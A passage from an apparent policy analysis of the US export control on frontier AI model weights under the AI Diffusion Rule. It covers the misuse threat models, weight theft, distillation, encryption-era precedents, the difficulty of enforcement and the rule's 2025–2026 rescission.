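4. Without a rule, developers would put weights where thieves can reach them.
5. A licence requirement prevents more harm than it causes.

The conclusion depends on all five premises. For instance, if rivals can download an equally good model, a licence requirement achieves little, however dangerous the model is.

### Weapons, cyber attacks and repression

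The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) cites two government assessments of the danger. In February 2024, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence said that AI models could enable advanced military and intelligence applications, help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction, support powerful cyber attacks and assist mass surveillance. In April 2024, the Department of Homeland Security likewise said that AI models could help states and other groups develop weapons of mass destruction. BIS gives the example of a chemical or biological model that would help novices by supplying protocols and troubleshooting failed steps.

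These were forecasts, and the experiments of the time gave them little support. In January 2024, RAND researchers reported that teams planning a biological attack on paper did no better with a chatbot than with the internet alone. The same month, OpenAI tested 100 biologists and students and found that access to GPT-4 made at most a slight difference. In its report on open weights that July, NTIA judged the evidence on marginal risks and benefits too thin to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. A model's marginal risk is the danger it adds to what people can already do with search engines and textbooks.

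BIS could answer that it was regulating the next generation of models, not GPT-4. Developers soon became more worried. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with extra safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make such weapons. OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT agent two months later.

The danger is harder to connect to the people a licence would stop. A novice who wants to make a weapon can't break into a well-guarded data centre. The Chinese state perhaps could, but it already employs weapons scientists. Its police can also run mass surveillance with face-recognition models trained on far fewer than 10^26 operations. So the claims about novices and surveillance do little to justify keeping frontier weights from a state. The argument is stronger for cyber operations, where a state gains from having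 many more competent hackers, and for the risk that stolen weights will leak from the first thief to everyone else.

People can also misuse a model without having its weights. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude Code tool to spy on about thirty organisations. ECCN 4E091 wouldn't have prevented this. But Anthropic detected the campaign, closed the accounts and warned the victims, which it couldn't have done if the group had been running its own copy. The UK AI Security Institute similarly says that users can quickly and cheaply remove an open-weight model's safeguards, whereas the provider of a closed model controls access and can add filters. Someone who steals a closed model's weights can also remove its safeguards and avoid the provider's controls.

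### The gap that chip controls leave

*Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (Heim 2025, RAND) describes computing power as the rule's main lever. Controls on chips alone leave a gap because training a model takes far more chips than running it. A training run at the threshold would occupy about 32,000 chips for 90 days, but a finished model the size of Kimi K3 fits into the memory of 35 Nvidia H100 chips, which hold 80 gigabytes each. Five servers with eight chips each would hold the model and leave some memory for the calculations, and a smuggler who can't supply the training cluster may well be able to supply those servers.

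The thief also saves a lot of money. If a chip rents for $2 an hour, the roughly 69 million chip-hours in that training run cost about $139 million, not counting failed experiments or salaries. On RAND's scale of attackers, a leading state agency's standard operation costs up to $10 million. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Comment on the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Framework for Artificial Intelligence* therefore calls the theft of weights a potential "compute shortcut." It considers hardware the most promising thing to control, but also asks BIS to secure key models stored abroad.

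One objection is that people who steal weights won't apply for a licence. A licence requirement affects theft only indirectly, by governing where lawful copies are kept and how their holders guard them. But it does directly restrict legal transfers. Before January 2025, a US laboratory could in principle have sold unpublished weights to a company in Shanghai without a licence, unless one of the separate rules on end users and end uses applied.

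The number of chips someone has also limits what they can do with a stolen model. Forty chips might be enough for a hacking unit, but not for an army or a national economy. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy stresses that companies need computing power to deploy models widely as well as to train them. The gap therefore matters most for harms a small group could cause with a few servers, and much less for military or economic uses that need thousands.

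### How far open models trailed

The third premise holds only while closed models are better than open ones, and estimates of that lead vary. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites a 2024 Epoch AI report that put open models 5 to 22 months behind, depending on the task. In October 2025, Epoch estimated an average lag of only about three months, using an index that combines many benchmarks. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *Open Questions On Open Weights* puts the lag at about six months and predicts it will stay there.

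The average performance gap between models can hide large differences between tasks. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's evaluator of AI models, compared DeepSeek's models with leading American ones. It found the largest gaps in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the best US model solved over 20 per cent more tasks than the best DeepSeek model. The cyber gap matters for export controls because BIS cited cyber attacks as one of the dangers.

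Comparisons of released models also understate what a thief could gain. If a developer finishes a model three months before releasing it, and an equally good open model appears six months after the release, someone who steals the weights right after training has them nine months before the open model appears. That lead shrinks to two months if the theft happens four months after the release.

BIS set no expiry date for the control. If a company serves a model for eighteen months and open models catch up after six, the licence requirement applies for the remaining twelve months to weights no better than those anyone can download for free. The rule excluded weaker closed models, but it compared models by training operations rather than capability, so the exclusion might not have ended the requirement in this case.

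A six-month lead can still be valuable. Astral Codex Ten argues that society could use closed models' lead over open ones to prepare for dangerous open models. The post uses this to argue against banning open weights, but it is also a reason to license closed weights, because a theft could eliminate the lead immediately.

Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, models how this protection weakens. Once a developer has demonstrated a capability, hardware improves, algorithms become more efficient and knowledge spreads, so the capability costs less to reproduce and more groups find it worth the cost. Suppose a capability costs $160 million to reproduce and the price halves every year. A group willing to pay $80 million can afford it after one year, and one willing to pay $20 million after three. A control on the original weights can delay these groups only until then. MIRI's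 *Response to RFC on AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) lists algorithmic progress among the things BIS should consider when it makes and updates such rules.

### Learning from a model's answers

A rival can also copy much of a model's ability by training its own model on the original's answers, a method called *distillation*. DeepSeek demonstrated this in January 2025, a week after the AI Diffusion Rule took effect. It used about 800,000 examples, most of them generated by its new R1 model, to train smaller open models made by other companies. One of these models, with 32 billion parameters, did better than OpenAI's o1-mini on a well-known mathematics competition.

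DeepSeek was using its own model, but American developers say Chinese companies have done the same with theirs. That month, OpenAI said it had seen signs of distillation by DeepSeek. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The same month, Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts against its Gemini models.

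Outsiders can't check most of these reports, and the companies have a commercial interest in explaining their rivals' success this way. DeepSeek has said it didn't deliberately train R1 on OpenAI's outputs, though the web pages it used to train the underlying model contained many answers that OpenAI's models had written.

If the reports are right, the control on weights missed an important route. If the 16 million exchanges averaged 2,000 tokens, they would total 32 billion tokens, or about 0.2 per cent of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek trained V3. Even if one company had used all of them, they would probably have fallen far below the ten per cent at which BIS began to count a teacher model's operations, and the company would not have needed a licence to ask the questions.

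Theft still has advantages over distillation. The student needs to be a capable model already, its developer needs chips to train it, and it may pick up the teacher's skill in mathematics without matching the teacher in other areas. The provider can also detect and block suspicious accounts. Someone who copies the weights gets all of the model's abilities, including those the provider never offers to the public.

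### Whether developers needed a rule

Frontier weights are among a developer's most valuable assets, so one might expect it to guard them even without a government requirement. By 2025 the leading companies were tightening their security. A developer also doesn't want to help its customers compete with it, and most closed models have never left servers that the developer or its cloud partner controls.

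But developers do sometimes share weights, and in two early cases the weights leaked. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted them on a public forum. In January 2024, a model from the French company Mistral appeared online, and Mistral's chief executive said that an employee of an early customer had leaked it. In both cases, people who already had access passed on a copy, so no break-in was needed. Both models were trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations, and a company might be more careful with a better model.

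Companies also had commercial reasons to put weights abroad. In April 2024, Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Reuters the following month that a later phase of the partnership could involve transferring model weights. He said the protective measures under consideration included a "vault within a vault", a separate section of the data centre with restricted access. This example supports the premise that weights would go abroad, but it doesn't show that Microsoft would have been careless with them.

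BIS already had influence over this deal, because exports of advanced chips to the United Arab Emirates had required a licence since October 2023. In the podcast *Janet Egan and Lennart Heim on the AI Diffusion Rule* (Frazier, Heim and colleagues, 2025), Heim points out that officials could attach any conditions they liked to such a licence, but negotiated them privately. The 2025 rule made the conditions public and applied them in countries where chips hadn't previously needed a licence.

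One economic argument for regulation is that even careful developers have an incentive to underinvest in security when other people would bear much of the damage from a theft. To use invented figures, suppose better security costs $30 million a year and cuts the annual chance of theft from five per cent to one. If the developer would lose $500 million in a theft, the better security saves it an expected $20 million a year, which is less than the security costs. If the theft would also do $2 billion of damage to everyone else, the total expected saving is $100 million a year, and the public would want the developer to buy the security. This is the best reply to the claim that commercial interest is enough to make developers protect their weights. But the argument applies equally to copies in the United States, which BIS left unregulated.

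### What the licence would have cost

At first, the control on weights would have imposed very little burden. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025), a law firm's summary, says the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) didn't believe any existing model met the parameters. Developers could also keep selling access through APIs, their usual business. In the BIS announcement, Gina Raimondo, then Secretary of Commerce, said the rule would manage the dangers without stifling innovation.

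The licensing requirement would have mainly burdened customers who wanted the weights themselves. In an open letter in favour of open-weight models, Microsoft (2026) says these customers want to keep control of their data, adapt models to their own needs and avoid dependence on one provider. Microsoft also concedes that developers can't control weights after releasing them and that modified versions are hard to trace. A customer who can't get a licensed copy from a closed developer can turn to an open model.

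*The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that the rule itself encouraged this. Because publishing freed foreign weights from the licence requirement, countries outside the favoured group had a reason to invest in open models, and CSIS expected them to move slowly out of American control. How much this matters depends on who makes the best open models. MacCarthy's *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026) reports that by August 2026, US start-ups and larger companies were widely using highly capable Chinese ones.

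Supporters had a good answer to the parallel complaint about chips, that China would supply them if the United States restricted exports. On the podcast that Frazier and colleagues recorded in January 2025, Heim said that Huawei's best chip was about four years behind Nvidia's. He had found only two models trained on Huawei's chips in a database of about 800, though only some 250 of the entries listed their hardware. Egan accepted that the rule could damage trust in American technology, but doubted that other countries would pay for an alternative chip supply chain.

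This answer doesn't apply to weights. China needs factories to replace Nvidia's chips, but anyone can copy an open Chinese model as soon as its developer posts it. The critics didn't press this point much. Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership*, for example, sets aside the control on weights and argues against the control on chips.

### The encryption controls of the 1990s

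The United States had tried once before to license exports of something anyone could copy for free, strong encryption software. In the early 1990s, the State Department treated it as a munition and generally allowed mass-market products abroad only if their keys were no longer than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and each additional bit doubles that number. Netscape made a browser with 128-bit keys for Americans and one with 40-bit keys for everyone else. In August 1995, the French researcher Damien Doligez broke a message protected by the weaker version in eight days, using about 120 ordinary workstations and a few larger computers.

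Strong encryption spread abroad anyway. Phil Zimmermann released his program PGP in 1991, and copies soon reached foreign computers over the internet. Federal investigators pursued him for about three years without bringing charges. In 1994, the State Department told engineer Phil Karn that he could freely export a textbook containing printed encryption code, but that a floppy disk with the same code was a munition. In 1995, MIT Press published PGP's code as a book. People abroad later scanned the printed code of a newer version and turned it back into a working program.

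In November 1996, President Clinton moved control of commercial encryption exports to the Commerce Department. For two years, companies could export products with 56-bit keys if they promised to develop a way for officials to recover users' keys. In July 1998, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, found a 56-bit key in 56 hours with a machine that cost less than $250,000. The next year, researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 foreign countries. Commerce dropped most of the restrictions in January 2000 and let companies sell retail products with keys of any length to most countries after a single review. Clinton's 1996 order is still among the legal authorities for parts of the regulations that BIS amended in 2025, as AGORA's copy of the rule shows.

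The controls did slow the spread of strong encryption in everyday software, but the weak versions stayed in software after the policy ended. In 2015, researchers showed that attackers could trick many modern browsers and websites into using "export-grade" keys that programmers had never removed.

The parallels with weights are clear. In both cases, the government set a numerical technical threshold that progress made less meaningful, exporters complained about foreign competition, and officials had to distinguish published information from the same information in a private file.

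Substitutes for weights are much harder to make, however. A good programmer abroad could write strong encryption from a textbook in a few weeks, but nobody can write frontier weights that way. Zimmermann also wanted everyone to have his program, whereas a closed developer already wants to keep its weights secret, so BIS would have reinforced its interests. And the encryption controls left foreign users with deliberately weak products, while a foreign customer under the AI Diffusion Rule could still query the full model. These differences make the precedent less discouraging for weights than it first appears. They matter less as open models improve, because a good enough open model gives foreigners a substitute, as the 805 foreign encryption products did in 1999.

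### Weights as speech

The encryption controls were also challenged in court. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, had written an encryption method called Snuffle and wanted to publish it as a paper and as source code. In 1992 he asked the State Department whether he needed a licence, and it said he did. He sued in 1995, arguing that making him ask permission to publish violated the First Amendment.

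Judge Marilyn Hall Patel held in April 1996 that source code is speech, and she later ruled against the licensing systems of both the State and Commerce Departments. In May 1999, a panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court agreed, two to one. The majority reasoned that programmers use source code to express ideas to one another, so the licence requirement was a *prior restraint*, a rule that forces people to get official approval before they speak. Such a system needs strict safeguards, but officials had almost unlimited discretion and faced no firm deadline or effective court review. The dissenting judge thought that encryption code is mainly functional and only occasionally expresses an idea.

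The Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion later that year to rehear the case with more judges. Commerce relaxed its rules before the rehearing took place, and a trial court dismissed the case in 2003 after the government said it wouldn't enforce the remaining rules against Bernstein. So the opinion binds no court. But in *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit also held that the First Amendment protects source code, while accepting that the government may have more room to regulate it because of what the code does.

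The case for protecting weights is weaker than the case for protecting Snuffle. An optimisation algorithm produces weights, and nobody can read an idea from the numbers. The Ninth Circuit panel expressly left open whether its reasoning covered object code, which weights resemble more closely. However, researchers study weights to learn how models work, and they exchange them for that purpose. BIS also gave opponents an argument by classifying weights as technology. In his 1996 order, President Clinton had insisted that the government controlled encryption software for its "functional capacity" rather than its information, and that such software should not count as technology.

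A court that treated weights as speech would probably still ask whether BIS was regulating their function and whether the rule restricted more communication than necessary. BIS could reply that a modern Bernstein was free to post his weights online, and that the rule restricted only private exchanges, such as sending unpublished weights to a few colleagues abroad. But the First Amendment can protect private communication too, and the Export Control Reform Act still exempts most BIS decisions from ordinary judicial review, so an objection to the procedure would have had some merit.

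A licence requirement for publishing weights would be much more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge, because it would bring back the kind of restriction that Bernstein challenged. BIS avoided such a challenge by exempting published weights, but the exemption also left open the loophole that CSIS described.

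## How a breach could have been found and punished

A developer could lawfully avoid the licence requirement by publishing its weights. If it kept them secret and sent them abroad without a licence, it was relying on the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) not finding out. To act against the developer, BIS had to know that the model was controlled and that a copy had moved. It also needed a penalty that would hurt whoever had moved the copy.

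The AI Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced", according to the November 2026 BIS rule that removed it, as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). No penalty or licence decision under ECCN 4E091 is publicly known, although BIS doesn't normally publish decisions on individual licences. The only direct evidence of how a breach could have been found and punished is the text of the AI Diffusion Rule. Anything further about weights is inferred from BIS's resources and from cases about chips, software and trade secrets.

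### Knowing that a model was controlled

Exporters classify their own items, so the developer would have counted the training operations itself, without having to send the count to anyone. BIS could have demanded the records later, but it would first have needed a reason to ask.

BIS would have learned about some models from classification requests. Section 748.3(f), which AGORA reproduces, let a company ask BIS to confirm that its model fell under the exclusion tied to the best published model. The general rules give BIS 14 days to answer such requests. But the requests would have given BIS a skewed picture, because a developer that counted 1.3 × 10^26 operations and hoped for the exclusion had a reason to file one, while a developer that counted 9.8 × 10^25 had no reason to, even if it had miscounted. A developer that was lying would certainly have kept quiet.

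Outsiders can roughly estimate the number of operations used in training from the hardware. Suppose the press reports that a company trained a model on 40,000 leading 2024 chips for "two to three months". Each chip might sustain between 3 × 10^14 and 4.5 × 10^14 operations per second. The low estimate, with 60 days of training, is 6.2 × 10^25 operations, and the high estimate, with 90 days, is 1.4 × 10^26. BIS could open an inquiry on this basis, but it would need the company's own logs to prove a violation. For a model several times over the threshold, a rough estimate would be enough to show that the model was controlled.

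### The reporting duty that disappeared

Under Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, developers had to report large training runs, and these reports would have given BIS much of this information. Developers also had to report who owned and possessed the weights and how the weights were protected. This reporting duty covered copies inside the United States, which 4E091 didn't. Companies with very large computing clusters had to report where the clusters were and how powerful they were.

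Commerce began collecting this information in early 2024 under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government demand information from industry. In September 2024, BIS proposed a permanent rule that would have required developers to report every quarter on any training run above the threshold that they were carrying out or planned to start within six months. BIS estimated that at most 15 companies would have anything to report.

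The reporting rule was still a proposal when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. If BIS had enforced the licence requirement for weights from that May, developers would have had no standing federal duty to report that a controlled model existed. BIS might still have been able to ask them under the Defense Production Act, which the revocation didn't repeal. It could have learned a lot from a short questionnaire because so few companies were involved.

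A separate proposal from January 2024 would have required cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers and report when one of them trained a large model that could help with cyber attacks. It wasn't in force either. Under red flag 28, providers didn't have to tell BIS what customers said about their export plans.

The lost reports mattered because BIS had chosen a very specific rule, a threshold of 10^26 operations, which is easy to enforce only if the regulator can see the count. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) compares specific rules for AI developers with broad principles such as "AI systems should be safe and secure". It finds specific rules easier to enforce, but more likely to become outdated and to encourage box-ticking. It also assumes that regulators have limited expertise and access to information.

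For a model trained abroad, BIS would also have had to show that the developer used chips subject to US controls. CBS News reported in *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* that a former OpenAI researcher published a paper in November 2026 claiming forensic evidence that leading Chinese models were trained on banned Nvidia chips. If the method holds up, it could help BIS show which chips a developer used, but BIS would still have to establish the number of training operations.

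### Thirteen minutes on an ordinary line

A model with a trillion parameters at one byte each takes up a terabyte, or 8 × 10^12 bits. A 10-gigabit line, which is ordinary in a data centre, can carry this in about 13 minutes. A one-gigabit office connection takes a little over two hours. Quantising the weights to half a byte each before sending them halves these times.

Model weights sent abroad electronically do not pass through a customs post. Exporters of controlled goods usually have to file an electronic declaration with the government, but the federal trade regulations exempt electronic transmissions. Officials therefore have no declaration to check against a licence, even when a company exports its weights lawfully.

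The companies that run the network can't easily detect an export of model weights. If the sender encrypts the file, they can see how much data was sent and where, but not what it contained. A data centre that sends out 100 gigabits per second moves about 1,080 terabytes a day, so a one-terabyte model adds less than 0.1 per cent to a day's traffic. Developers also have good reasons to copy weights between their own sites, so a large transfer isn't suspicious in itself.

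BIS relied mainly on documents and on the cooperation of the companies that held the weights:

| Means | What BIS could get from it | What it could reveal about weights |
|---|---|---|
| Half-yearly reports from validated end users | Chip inventories and delivery dates, plus customer lists from national validated end users | Nothing about copies |
| Records that validated end users kept for five years | The records, on request | Transfers that the company had written down |
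| Audits and on-site reviews | A look at records and facilities | Whether the company was meeting the storage conditions |
| Yearly attestation by an outside assessor | Confirmation that the data centre met the NIST requirements | Weak security, but not an earlier theft |
| Usage logs and monitoring of output rates | The logs, on request | An unusual flow of data out of the building |
| Red flag 28 | Nothing directly | What a customer told its cloud provider |

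Most of these provisions were written for chips. Every February and August, a validated end user had to account for its advanced chips at each facility, including those it had lost, scrapped or resold. If chips were stolen during delivery, the user had 30 days to tell BIS. The guidelines don't expressly require it to report stolen weights. Paragraph 11 does require a validated end user to notify BIS whenever it has failed to meet a requirement, and a theft will often expose such a failure. But a company can meet every requirement and still lose its weights to a skilled attacker, and it could then argue that it had nothing to report.

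BIS would have known even less about companies that received weights under License Exception AIA without being validated end users. The exception included the storage conditions but not the reporting and audit duties in paragraphs 10 and 11. Such a company in Japan would not have had to send BIS a half-yearly report. It would only have had to make the assessor's attestation available, and not until eight months after the licence requirement was due to apply to exporters.

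Monitoring output rates was the best way to notice a copy of the weights as it was being sent out. Suppose an interface normally sends no more than 20,000 bytes of text per second. At this rate, sending a terabyte would take about 19 months. Sending it in 13 minutes would require a rate more than 60,000 times as high. Even a crude alarm would catch that, but it would alert the company rather than BIS.

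This works well enough if the company is the victim of a theft, because it wants to stop the thief, though it may still hesitate to tell the government and its customers. California's frontier AI law does little to change this, since developers have to report a theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. If the company itself is breaking the rule, its managers can approve the transfer and ignore the alarm. BIS would then probably depend on an employee or a business partner to come forward, or on the company to confess. BIS encourages confessions by capping the base penalty at half the usual level for companies that disclose their own violations.

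Red flags are more useful to BIS for proving a violation than for finding one. Under the EAR, being aware that something is highly probable counts as "knowledge", as Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* (2025) explains. A cloud provider that ignored an obvious warning about its customer couldn't later claim that it didn't know.

BIS has kept this approach for chips. In guidance issued when it announced the rule's withdrawal, it recommended that exporters visit data centres or rely on independent auditors. According to The National Law Review, BIS expects exporters under the November 2026 rule to keep records of the checks that foreign data centres make on their own customers. A data centre that won't provide enough information is itself a red flag.

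### Technical checks inside data centres

Researchers have proposed ways to check compliance that rely less on companies' own records. The AI Diffusion Rule already included one method. Applicants for national validated end user status had to describe how they could verify that their chips hadn't left the country, and BIS suggested "ping times to nearby secure servers" as an example. A ping time is how long a signal takes to reach a machine and come back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and a smuggler can delay a reply but can't make it travel faster, so a chip that replies within 4 milliseconds can't be more than 400 kilometres away.

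Inspectors can't detect copied weights by timing a model's replies, because a model in Dublin replies just as quickly after someone has copied its weights to Shanghai. They have to look for other evidence.

In 2023, the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to verify the scale of a training run without repeating all of it. Chips would occasionally record a snapshot of the weights during training, and the developer would keep a full account of how it trained the model. Inspectors would examine a sample of the chips, repeat short stretches of the training and check that the results match the snapshots. This could have given BIS evidence of the number of operations used in training without relying on the developer's word. But someone would first have had to build the recording system into the chips or their software, and the developer would have had to let inspectors see closely guarded secrets.

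A developer can encrypt the stored weights and have a separate server release the key only to approved machines. An auditor can then compare the server's log with the list of places where the model may run. The developer can also put a tamper-resistant device on the outgoing line to limit and record the flow of data. Both measures make it harder to copy the weights unnoticed, but an insider with access to the decrypted file can bypass them by carrying it out on a drive.

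To help trace leaks, a developer can watermark each copy of the weights with tiny changes that identify its recipient but don't affect how the model works. Mistral's chief executive said that the copy of its model that leaked in January 2024 was watermarked. Investigators need the leaked copy to check its watermark, so this doesn't help if an intelligence service steals a model and runs it in secret.

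BIS required output rates to be limited and monitored, but it didn't require any of these other checks for weights. Some of them weren't ready for use on thousands of chips, and a developer would have to trust the inspectors and their devices as much as its own staff. Key servers and watermarks are more practical, and BIS could have added them to the storage conditions without a new legal theory.

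### Penalties under the 2018 Act

Under the Export Control Reform Act, a person who wilfully breaks the export rules faces up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million per violation. BIS can also impose administrative penalties without proving intent. The maximum fine per violation is $374,474 (in 2025) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher. BIS can also bar the offender from exporting. According to GAO, the Act makes Commerce solely responsible for investigating violations and enforcing the rules, though the Justice Department prosecutes criminal cases.

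The maximum penalty is $374,474 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. BIS can calculate the value of a chip shipment from the invoice, but weights are harder to value because a company might give them to a foreign partner for nothing. If BIS valued the weights at the cost of the computing for a training run at the threshold, roughly $139 million, the maximum would be $278 million. If it valued them at zero because nobody had paid, the maximum would be $374,474. A company couldn't count on the lower figure, because BIS's penalty guidelines allow the agency to consider the market value or the benefit to the offender when documents don't show a price. But few companies have ever sold a copy of a frontier model's weights, so lawyers could argue for years over what one is worth.

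Under paragraph 19, BIS could also revoke a validated end user's status and refuse it chips. A company that spends billions of dollars on chips every year would probably fear this more than a fine.

These penalties are a serious threat to a company with offices, customers and managers in the United States. They matter much less to an engineer who has already moved to Shanghai with a copy of the weights, and a foreign intelligence service can ignore them. BIS could still punish the company for breaking the conditions of its exception if careless storage had made the theft possible.

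### Staff and money

BIS's Under Secretary, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress in July 2026 that the agency's enforcement resources were "spread too thin". In his testimony, Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*, said that officials had more cases and leads than they could handle. His figures for the enforcement unit, and those for the whole agency in Torres (2026), in *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*, show how much BIS wanted to grow:

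| | Fiscal year 2026 | Requested for 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Budget of the whole agency | $235 million | $450 million |
| Budget of the enforcement unit | $122 million | $301 million |
| Positions in the enforcement unit | 299 | 669 |
| Enforcement officials stationed abroad | 25 | 65 |

An agency head asking for money has a reason to describe his staff as overworked, but BIS has long been small. GAO reported in June 2025 that BIS's funded positions had risen from 403 in fiscal year 2013 to 585 in 2024, while its funding roughly doubled. Congress may also give BIS less than it wants. For fiscal year 2026, BIS (2025) requested $303 million, $68 million more than it received.

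The 25 officials abroad would have found weights particularly hard to check. BIS uses end-use checks, in which officials visit a foreign customer, to confirm that an exported item is where it should be. Officials can check chips by counting the machines and reading the serial numbers. They can also confirm that a file of weights is in the building, but not whether there are other copies elsewhere.

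On the other hand, BIS would have needed only a few people who understood how frontier developers train and store their models, rather than hundreds of agents, to watch a handful of those companies. The request for 2027 includes 38 specialised engineers, who would decide which items need a licence and serve as technical witnesses in criminal cases, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS looks to significantly expand enforcement in FY 2027*. If only five of them worked on weights, BIS would have one engineer for every three of the 15 companies in its 2024 estimate.

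### Cases about software and know-how

BIS can impose large penalties once it has a case. Kessler said that penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, and that administrative penalties in 2026 had already reached twice the 2025 amount by July. A few big cases account for much of this, so the totals are a poor measure of how many violations BIS finds. The three settlements he mentioned total $383 million, including $252 million from Applied Materials over chipmaking equipment. The other two involved software, which is closer to model weights than equipment is. Bosch agreed to pay $36 million over microelectronics and automotive software that reached a company on the Entity List, and Cadence Design Systems received a $95 million penalty over chip design software.

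In the Cadence case, a Chinese military university on the Entity List bought from the company under another name. The Justice Department said the conduct ran from 2015 to 2021. A sales manager in China told colleagues to use the cover name in English because the subject was "too sensitive". Cadence pleaded guilty in July 2025.

A company that sold controlled weights to a forbidden customer would probably leave similar evidence in its contracts, payments and emails, so the Cadence case is a reason to think BIS could punish a commercial sale of weights. But Cadence's penalty came four years after the conduct ended. Open models have recently trailed the best closed ones by months, so a penalty this late would come long after the buyer had got most of the benefit and could only deter future sellers.

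The theft of AI know-how from Google better shows what happens when an insider acts alone. Starting in May 2022, engineer Linwei Ding copied confidential information about Google's AI chips and supercomputers into a notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. Google discovered uploads in December 2023. In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets.

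Google took about a year and a half to discover Ding's theft, and it still found out before the government did. A terabyte of weights is much harder to move unnoticed than a collection of PDF files, so someone stealing weights might have been caught sooner. Prosecutors didn't need export law to convict Ding, and trade secrets law covers stolen weights too, including copies that never leave the United States. Control 4E091 would have added a way to punish an owner that sent its own weights to a forbidden recipient, since that isn't theft.

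### The record on smuggled chips

Chips are bulky, have serial numbers and come from very few suppliers, but large numbers still seem to have reached China illegally. According to CBS News, the research institute Epoch AI estimated in April 2026 that smugglers brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million advanced AI chips in 2024 and 2025. Even the lower figure is about nine times the number needed to train a model at the threshold in 90 days. The upper figure is more than five times the lower, so such estimates are uncertain even for physical goods.

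Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations* reports that a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice Departments in November 2026 counted 17 defendants in six investigations of chip smuggling under the Trump administration. An indictment is only an accusation, and the number of defendants doesn't show what share of the smugglers the government caught.

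Whether BIS's leaders wanted these cases is also disputed. In December 2026, CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* cited four unnamed people who said that dozens of investigations had nearly stopped in 2025. They blamed interference by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, Kessler and others, and said that frustrated investigators had begun passing cases to the FBI. Lutnick's spokesman called any allegation of interference "completely false". BIS added no company to the Entity List between 9 October 2025 and November 2026, which fits the insiders' account but could also reflect a decision to protect trade talks with China. If the insiders are right, more staff alone wouldn't have made BIS enforce a control on weights reliably.

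The investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia servers, shows how BIS works when it does pursue a lead. Commerce opened the case in 2024 after its monitoring systems flagged a possible diversion of chips. Citing a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice Departments, MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* reports that Commerce asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025 and inspected Megaspeed's site with the Singaporean authorities in June. Nvidia stopped selling to the company that month, and the Justice Department took over the criminal investigation. The two departments announced no charges when they published the statement in November 2026.

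BIS could follow physical goods at each step. Nvidia knew what it had sold, and inspectors could look for the servers. If Megaspeed had instead received a copy of a frontier model, BIS would have had no shipments to monitor and perhaps no seller to ask. The inspectors in Singapore could have found the file where it belonged while another copy was running in China.

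## What it meant to rescind the rule: non-enforcement in 2025, removal in 2026

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the AI Diffusion Rule. ABC News reported that the department "has rescinded" it. In law the rule was still there. An agency that no longer wants one of its rules can take three steps, and they have different effects:

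- *Announcing a rescission* tells the public what the agency plans. It changes nobody's legal duties.
- *Declining to enforce* the rule binds the agency's own officials for as long as the instruction stands. Companies still have the duty, but the agency won't punish them for ignoring it.
- *Amending the regulations* ends the duty from the date the amendment takes effect.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the rescission and stopped enforcement on the same day in May 2025. It amended the regulations on 19 November 2026.

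### The statement of 13 May 2025

In the press release *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with new requirements, and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler told enforcement officials not to enforce the rule. BIS said it planned to publish a regulation formalising the rescission and would issue a replacement later. The press release doesn't mention model weights.

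Lawyers noticed that the rule had not yet been rescinded. Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) described an "intent to rescind". In *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs* (2025), Baker McKenzie wrote that BIS had "initiated" a rescission but had given no date or content for the replacement.

An agency can't repeal a regulation by press release, because federal law requires it to publish the repeal of a general rule in the Federal Register. The Export Control Reform Act doesn't exempt BIS from this requirement, but it does exempt BIS from the usual duty to propose a change and wait for comments. BIS could therefore have published a short removal notice within days, so the eighteen-month wait must have had other causes, such as the wish to have a replacement ready.

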